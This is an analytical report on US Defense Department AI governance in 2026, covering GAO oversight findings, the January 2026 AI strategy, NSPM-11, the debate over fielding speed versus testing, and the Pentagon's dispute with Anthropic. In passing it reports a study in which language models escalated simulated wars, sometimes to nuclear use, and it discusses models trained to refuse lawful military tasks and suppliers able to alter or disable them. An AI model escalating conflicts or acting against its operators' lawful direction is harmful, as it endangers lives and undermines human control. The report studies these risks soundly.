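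The 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons still appears to be in force in late 2026. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions and wrote that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Because the directive is department policy, the secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, he must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

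### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, is the fullest outside account of how the department applies Responsible AI. A Senate committee requested it in 2024. GAO sought to determine what Responsible AI means, who carries it out, how much progress they have made and what hinders them.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one use of AI each. GAO also drew on CDAO's records and officials' statements, and its descriptions of the projects go up to March 2026.

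The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials thought the real total was higher and were still collecting information. The number is a poor measure of scale because Maven, with many thousands of users, and a small experiment might each count as one use.

The Azerbaijani news agency Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026) described most of the ten projects:

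- The Army plans to give its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle sensors that find and track enemy drones.
- The Navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed vessels.
- Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS, which lets air and sea drones from different makers work together.
- Cyber Command is developing agents for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University.
- The Marine Corps is testing agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters.
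- The Space Force wants to distinguish disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit.

Intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and video for military objects.

The ten had made more progress on setting up oversight than on defining what the systems must do. All had taken at least one step towards governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. Those projects are the most likely to end up like the patrol boat that had no stop button. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. Their managers may still add requirements, though changes usually cost more once a builder has started work.

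Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. If nobody monitors it, a unit could learn about distribution shift from a failed mission. The three may have expected another office to decide later, but monitoring requires logs and access to field data, and the contract should provide for both from the start.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four had identified none. The four are more worrying, although NPR presented the six as a reason for concern. Target recognition and agents both fail in well-known ways, so a team that reports no risks has probably not looked hard enough, unless its project has barely begun.

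GAO cautioned that ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are. Even if the sample had been random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share from 7 to 65 percent. Officials were also reporting on their own projects, and they answered before the January 2026 strategy.

The evidence on the central offices is stronger because it comes from staffing and task records. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components discuss shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had put other work first, including guidance on generative AI. Four components said they had difficulties during this gap that collaboration could have eased. The survey took place almost entirely during the same period. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cites differing interpretations of the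 guidance as an example of a problem the council could resolve. The council still has no charter stating its members' duties or how often it must meet.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The department leaves most of the implementation to its components, which have designated or hired their own Responsible AI leads, so the division's three staff do not handle all 378 reported uses of AI themselves. But six of the ten components wanted more sharing of tools and good practice, and three people would struggle to provide that centrally.

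By April 2026, nearly four years after publishing the Pathway, the department had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks. The count gives every task equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the department did the easy ones first.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short to judge its response, so its record on earlier recommendations is a better test. In March 2022, according to HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*, the department accepted seven GAO recommendations, including one to define who does what when its organisations collaborate on AI. GAO later found that the department had carried out another by setting up an annual review of its AI strategy. The recommendation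 on collaboration was still open in October 2026, and GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on it.

Members of Congress have made similar complaints. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said the department often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". According to Military Times, three Democratic senators wrote in September 2026 that the rush to adopt AI might be getting ahead of efforts to govern it.

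The office in charge of Responsible AI has also moved further from the top of the department. CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when he placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, said the move would signal to the force that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters replied that it would bring research and operational use closer together.

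Shanahan's prediction about priority looks wrong, given how fast the department has since spread AI. The move does create a problem for oversight, because the under secretary, Emil Michael, now promotes AI adoption, supervises the Responsible AI staff and gives one of the approvals that an autonomous weapon needs before development. If those staff think he is moving too fast, they have to complain to him first.

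### A workforce the department can't count

The department needs engineers who can retrain a model and testers who can design a trial. It also needs contracting officers who know which data to ask for, lawyers who understand how a weapon selects targets, and commanders who know when not to use a tool. Daniels told Military Times that the whole force needs AI literacy because warfighters will decide when to deploy these systems.

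The department can't say how many of these people it has. GAO reported in December 2023 that the department had described the AI jobs it needs but hadn't finished identifying the people and posts that match. The remaining step is mostly clerical. Personnel databases hold a code for each kind of work, and once staff have entered the AI codes, a manager can look up how many AI testers the Navy has and how many of their posts are vacant. Without the codes, a service can't forecast how many people it will need to train, and it could have skilled people in the wrong jobs without knowing it.

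GAO found that nobody was responsible for finishing this work and that it had no deadline. In August 2024 the department said it would code the jobs by September 2026 and complete related changes by March 2027, but needed more money. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025. In October 2026 GAO was still asking Congress to require the department to assign someone to do the work and set a timeline.

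In addition to the codes, the department needs the qualification program that GAO listed among the unfinished steps, because a personnel clerk could label a post "AI engineer" even if the person in it has never trained a model.

### Who owns the data from operations

Images from operations are the best material for retraining, but the armed forces don't always have the right to use them. Suppose a company flies surveillance drones for an army under a contract that covers the live video but not the stored recordings or the corrections that analysts made on the company's software. When the launcher tool starts to fail in snow, the army wants another company to retrain it on that winter's video. The army first has to ask the drone company, which may charge a high price or decline to help a competitor.

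Under US defence purchasing rules, the government's rights to technical data and software mostly depend on who paid for the development. They are broad if the government paid for everything and narrow if the company did, and commercial products usually come with the seller's standard licence. Officials wrote these rules for drawings, manuals and code, and they fit trained models badly because a model's parameters may reflect both a company's private images and an army's combat footage.

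Contracts therefore have to deal separately with raw recordings, labels, operators' corrections, test results and the model itself. The army has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor, because changing vendors afterwards could mean losing years of data.

If the army asks for everything, companies that have spent their own money on a model may refuse to hand it over or decide not to bid. A narrower clause would give the army full use of data from its own missions and the right to test and retrain the model, while letting the company keep its source code and earlier training data.

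According to USNI News' *GAO Report on DoD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023), the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI in 2023, though some advice was available through Tradewind, CDAO's AI marketplace. Data rights were a key factor for the companies GAO interviewed. GAO later found that the department didn't require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract terms on data rights and testing. A buyer in one service can therefore repeat a mistake that another service has already made.

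The September 2026 software rules require companies that supply AI coding tools to guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This protects the department's code and data from misuse by vendors, but it doesn't give the army any right to the drone company's recordings.

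### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would have "service-like authorities", so it could do some work that normally belongs to the Army or Navy, such as developing and buying equipment. US Special Operations Command already has similar powers. Each service would also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

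An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command and trying out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". Under this approach, operators work with engineers and companies in short development cycles, and decisions and money move closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that the systems would be tested in exercises, and in combat where possible, to determine which ones to expand. The services would also create career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, which could help with the workforce problem.

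Hegseth can't create the full command alone, because a new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained. The project's leaders planned to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

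The arrangement could make responsibility clearer. If a drone fails in snow, its operators, buyers and engineers would all answer to one commander, who could pay for the repair. Today the operators may belong to one organisation while another controls the budget.

It would also put the people who want a system quickly in charge of much of the evidence about whether it works. That makes an outside tester more valuable, just after the department cut its operational test office. Testing in combat is a particular concern because troops and any nearby civilians bear the risk, and nobody can rerun the mission to find out what went wrong, even though a real enemy exposes faults that no exercise would. The announcements also leave open whether an autonomous prototype would go through the directive's second review before a unit used it in combat.

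### Britain's named officers

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's 2022 ethical principles into instructions that cover a system from planning to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for applying the rules there, so staff know whom to ask when they have doubts about a project.

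The American components have Responsible AI leads too, so the two systems differ less than their documents suggest. The main difference is the role's standing, since Britain set it out in a formal defence publication and the United States in an implementation plan that still had 29 unfinished tasks in 2026. An appointment doesn't show that an officer has enough time, staff or authority to stop a bad project. A GAO-style survey of ten British projects would be a better test.

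### NATO and shared models

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the five American principles, with lawfulness added. The allies agree more easily on the wording of such principles than on what to share with each other.

Suppose the United States gives Norway a model that finds missile launchers. Norway needs to know whether the training images included snow, but the United States keeps them secret because they may reveal what its satellites can see. Norwegian engineers might also be barred from retraining the model. Norway has a treaty duty to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, which is difficult if it doesn't know when the weapon's targeting software fails.

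The allies can avoid part of this problem. Norway could run the model on its own winter images and keep both the images and the results. The United States could supply error rates for each type of terrain without supplying the pictures. Neither step would rule out a backdoor, and Norway would have to repeat its tests after every update.

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, which makes it easier for headquarters to use the same information. Each ally still decides what intelligence to contribute and what its forces may attack. If one ally withholds a recent photograph of a school, the others may rely on an outdated label for the building.

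### Concerns in Chinese military journals

Chinese military writers describe many of the same difficulties. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about a shortage of good military data, weak testing, networks that an enemy could attack and systems that commanders couldn't understand or trust. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have little combat data of their own for training models.

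These articles are useful because the authors had little reason to make their own armed forces look weak. But they may not know what secret programs have achieved, and some may exaggerate a problem to win funding or repeat concerns from American studies. Censors also limit what the authors can publish. The review predates the Chinese military research that uses DeepSeek's models, so it is better evidence of which problems the authors took seriously than of how well Chinese systems work in 2026.

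China's diplomatic position leaves room for many autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed treating them as unacceptable only if they have all of five features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they start. On a literal reading, a lethal weapon that chooses its own targets would not count as unacceptable if it had a working stop button.

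## Whether faster fielding justifies weaker assurance

In January 2026, the US Defense Department decided that its tests, reviews and approvals took too long. Its leaders argued that warfighters lose more by waiting for AI than by using AI that still has faults. That is plausible for a tool that drafts emails, but much less so for one that proposes targets.

### The January 2026 strategy

In a memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It named seven "pace-setting projects" to show how fast the rest of the department should work.

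| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies compete to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, with results that feed into development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
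| Project Grant | Replacing fixed deterrence postures with changing pressure whose effects staff can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for about three million people, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | A quick and secure method for building agents that do office work |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress monthly. The strategy gave these leaders six months, until 9 July 2026, to have the intended users demonstrate a first version. Each service, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that forcing them to copy the approach could spread AI through the whole department, which a set of pilot projects would not do.

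A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. The strategy lists testing, certification, authority to operate, contracting and hiring among the barriers. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for fiscal 2026 sets binding requirements alongside the strategy's deadlines, and the board can't waive the act's requirements.

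The strategy also directs CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. This is a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that can't meet the deadline may lose the contract. Any testing has to fit into those 30 days, along with security checks, installation and operator training.

According to the strategy, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means agreement between what a model does and what its developers or users intend. The strategy doesn't define alignment, give evidence for the comparison or distinguish between kinds of use. It requires measurement of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and bases future funding mainly on the last two, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

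Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law, and said the days of "equitable AI" were over. If staff drop the department's "equitable" principle because they see it as social ideology, they could also lose a useful accuracy check, such as testing whether a launcher detector mistakes lorries for launchers more often in some regions.

### Memorandum 11 and assurance

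President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and replaces a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to adoption.

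The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) still makes assurance one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. A system built to detect launchers in deserts would have to work to some degree in snow.

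The same pillar requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that warfighters depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The memorandum set deadlines for the work on assurance. The department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. A separate plan for computing resources was to include an AI test range, if Congress funded it. Hegseth had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, but he seems to have missed that date.

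War on the Rocks criticised the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The text supports most of this criticism. The memorandum says who should write the test methods, but not who should run the tests on each new model. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

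### The case for speed

GAO reports that major US weapons programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, and that each month of delay keeps warfighters relying on older, less capable equipment. A program that began in 2014 and took 12 years would deliver a design that predates all modern language models.

Waiting for approval also means living with the old software's errors for longer. Suppose a staff produces 1,000 summaries a month with a model that makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of them, and a new model would halve that rate. A 15-month approval would then lead to 750 mistakes that the new model would have avoided. The old process made more sense for software that rarely changed, because an approval stayed valid for years. The Pentagon's own computing facilities also need accreditation, which War on the Rocks reports takes six to 18 months, or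 more than two years if they are classified or complex.

Rivals are adopting AI too. An enemy that can retrain its drones in a week will exploit a force that needs a year, however carefully that force tests. The strategy therefore calls for updates to reach warfighters "faster than the enemy can adapt". The threat is a good reason to build a fast update process, but it doesn't show that adopting AI faster produces systems that work. In CSET's 2024 review, Chinese military writers worried about weak testing in their own forces.

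Use in the field exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Use in Ukraine revealed Maven's trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets, and engineers could retrain the software because staff were already using it. A longer laboratory test in North Carolina might never have included either condition. The department is now using competitive trials to buy small drones quickly. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the department planned to buy about 60,000 from vendors after the second round.

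Supporters of speed also question some of the research behind the warnings. The best-known example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), in which language models played the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But the models made every decision without staff, superiors or lawyers, and one lacked the usual safety training. No known Pentagon system gives a language model that authority. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also argues that human oversight and accountability rules already guard against catastrophic risks.

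The objection is fair in that the study is weak evidence about what a headquarters would do with a model's advice. But the advice may still be unsafe, because people who are tired or short of time may approve what the software proposes. A better experiment would give the same crisis to officers with and without a model and compare their decisions. CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) finds that supporters and opponents of adoption both exaggerate, and calls for more evidence from each side.

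### The case for assurance

Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, testing is part of making a tool useful, because warfighters stop using tools that perform poorly. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven when they found it useless. Soldiers in the robotic mule experiments stayed doubtful even after the machine improved. If a commander skips a one-month test and the unit then refuses to use the tool for a year, the unit starts using it 11 months later than it would have with the test. GAO's October 2026 review similarly says responsible development lets warfighters adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

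**Shared models spread errors.** Suppose three headquarters independently review the same building, and each has a 5 percent chance of missing an outdated label. The chance that all three miss it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three rely on one model with the same 5 percent chance of missing it, the chance is one in 20. The second and third reviews then add nothing, although the building has officially passed three checks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that errors can cascade this way until a system identifies civilians as targets and overlooks real threats.

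*Issue 290* (2026) of the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition newsletter describes how fast purchasing can create an "illusion of success". A system does well in a small demonstration, and its leaders get credit for quick delivery. Maintenance problems and missing data rights become apparent years later, when someone else is in charge.

Critics, including Khlaaf and West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also say that officials and companies use national security to justify lower safety standards. In nuclear power and other dangerous fields, engineers establish how much risk is acceptable and then show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have replaced this method with vaguer ideas of safety and cite an arms race as the reason to adopt military AI quickly. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable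 Defense Strategy* similarly objects that officials present haste as necessary to stay ahead of China while questions about performance and accountability remain unanswered.

Motives are hard to prove, and armed forces have good reasons to accept more risk in an emergency than a power company would. But the January strategy fits Khlaaf and West's description in one respect, because it ranks the risk of delay above the risk of faults without stating how many faults are acceptable. Others can examine a commander's decision to accept a 10 percent error rate only if someone has measured that rate.

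### When a test is worth the wait

A rough calculation can show where the two sides part. Suppose a tool brings a benefit $b$ for each month of use, and testing it first would take $d$ months. The tool has a serious fault with probability $p$, and the test would catch that fault with probability $q$. If nobody catches it, the fault does harm $H$ before users notice and stop. Ignoring the time for repairs, testing first is worthwhile if

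$$p\,q\,H > b\,d$$

The table uses invented numbers, with a 20 percent chance of a fault and a test that catches half of all faults.

| | Office tool, one-month test | Office tool, one-week test | Targeting tool, one-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per month | 1,000 hours saved | 1,000 hours saved | 2 lives saved |
| Harm from an uncaught fault | 3,000 hours lost | 3,000 hours lost | 30 lives lost |
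| Expected harm the test prevents | 300 hours | 300 hours | 3 lives |
| Cost of waiting | 1,000 hours | 250 hours | 2 lives |
| Better choice | Field now | Test first | Test first |

Someone who believes the targeting tool would save four lives a month reaches the opposite conclusion about it. Much of the public argument is about $b$ and $H$, but for most systems nobody has published an estimate of either.

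**Reversible errors** keep $H$ small. An officer who spots a mistake in a draft can correct it in a minute. But an error is only reversible if someone notices it in time. A clerk could have corrected the outdated database label for the school in Minab on any working day for years. Nobody did before CENTCOM used it to choose a target, and the missile strike on the school could not be undone.

**Office and lethal uses** therefore need different standards. CFR's strongest examples for faster adoption are using AI to draft contracts in hours instead of weeks and to predict maintenance problems. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence for policy, supports both adoption and guardrails, and wrote that the bar for safety must stay "very high" when AI plays a role in the use of force. These positions are compatible, but the strategy makes them harder to combine because its 30-day goal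 applies both to a model that edits emails and to one that ranks targets.

The department could keep the 30-day timeline for office work and require a completed trial before the same model supports a strike. Staff would have to apply that rule based on how they use the output, regardless of which product generated it. For example, an officer could use GenAI.mil to write a summary for office work, but the model would need a completed trial before he could paste that summary into a target file.

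Fast testing would settle much of the dispute by shrinking $d$. The Federation of American Scientists proposes continuous benchmarking, in which testers run shared tasks on every new version of a model. Guertin, Schmidt and Robert (2026) examine the same problem for military software generally in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*.

Some of this is already practical, such as comparing two versions of a model on stored images or revising flight software overnight, as the X-62A team did. Trials with crews, bad weather and an opposing force are harder to shorten. A force could prepare for them by keeping a standing test range, crews on call and scenarios that vendors haven't seen. Trials of a new model would then start within days instead of months.

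Such preparation needs money and people. According to War on the Rocks, CDAO's Responsible AI staff began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost people to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The operational test office is also smaller, and the department has shortened its deadlines faster than it has reduced the time its tests take.

Early checks can also save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggles to deliver quickly, and its title recommends speeding delivery by requiring mature technologies. A program built on an immature technology can lose years when the technology fails. GAO's finding covers weapons in general, so it is only indirect evidence about a language model that changes every few months.

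### The July demonstrations

The seven projects were meant to provide evidence for the strategy. War on the Rocks reported that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status. The department doesn't appear to have published any results since.

Some of the projects had made progress, however. Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that CDAO had chosen companies including Anduril, AeroVironment and Lockheed Martin for a Swarm Forge event about five weeks before the deadline. GenAI.mil had more than a million users by then. Some demonstrations may also have taken place in secret, since several projects concern intelligence or strikes. "Missed" may therefore be too strong a word for some of the seven projects, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

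If the projects did run late, that is evidence against one of the assumptions behind the waiver board, that rules were the main obstacle. War on the Rocks lists shortages of staff, computing power, usable data and evaluation alongside slow authorisation. The board can waive a hiring form, but it can't supply engineers who are ready to start, and a security clearance alone can take most of a year.

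Six months was a short deadline, so missing it doesn't mean a demonstration failed. The lack of public reporting is a bigger problem than the delay. The strategy promised "transparent metrics for results" to drive competition between teams. If the department shared those metrics only internally, Congress and the public can't tell whether the faster process produced anything that works.

### The dispute with Anthropic

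Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Under the January strategy, officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

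The Pentagon argues that limits on military force are for Congress, the courts and elected leaders to set, and that a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a lawful task because a company disapproves. Anthropic argues that a developer may choose what it sells, and that these two uses are dangerous enough to exclude. According to War on the Rocks, leaving such decisions to companies creates problems, but the department weakens its claim to be the only judge when it can't evaluate the models independently.

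In late February 2026 Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that lets the government exclude a company's products from its purchases. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

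In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

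The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges upheld the designation because the company builds restrictions into Claude and the department could reasonably fear that it would change the model to block work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an ABC News report that Formosa Deportiva carried.

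The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the required notice and chance to respond.

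Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They told the court that the Pentagon had decided first and found reasons later, and that companies will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

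### Dependence on suppliers

The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and CENTCOM used Claude through Maven from the first day. CENTCOM was thus relying in combat on a supplier that the secretary had just called a risk. It couldn't replace the model overnight, whichever side was right about the contract.

A supplier can limit a model in several ways, and each needs its own remedy. "Any lawful use" language removes restrictions in the contract but not refusals that the supplier trained into the model. Testers can find those refusals only by giving the model lawful military tasks and recording which ones it declines. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could also change it or switch it off. The department can prevent that by running a fixed copy on its own computers, but the copy will fall behind the newest version unless the supplier keeps delivering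 updates.

A second supplier gives the department an alternative if one company refuses or fails. According to War on the Rocks, only one company was authorised to supply frontier models for the department's most highly classified networks until 1 May, when the department raised the number to eight. The January strategy also requires modular systems, so that engineers can replace one company's component without the main contractor's help.

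Replacing a model still takes more work than swapping a part. If a staff has built 50 agents around Claude and tests each with 200 tasks, switching models means checking 10,000 results, and operators also have to learn where the new model fails. If each of the eight companies releases a new model every three months, the department will receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days, and each will have its own 30-day deadline.
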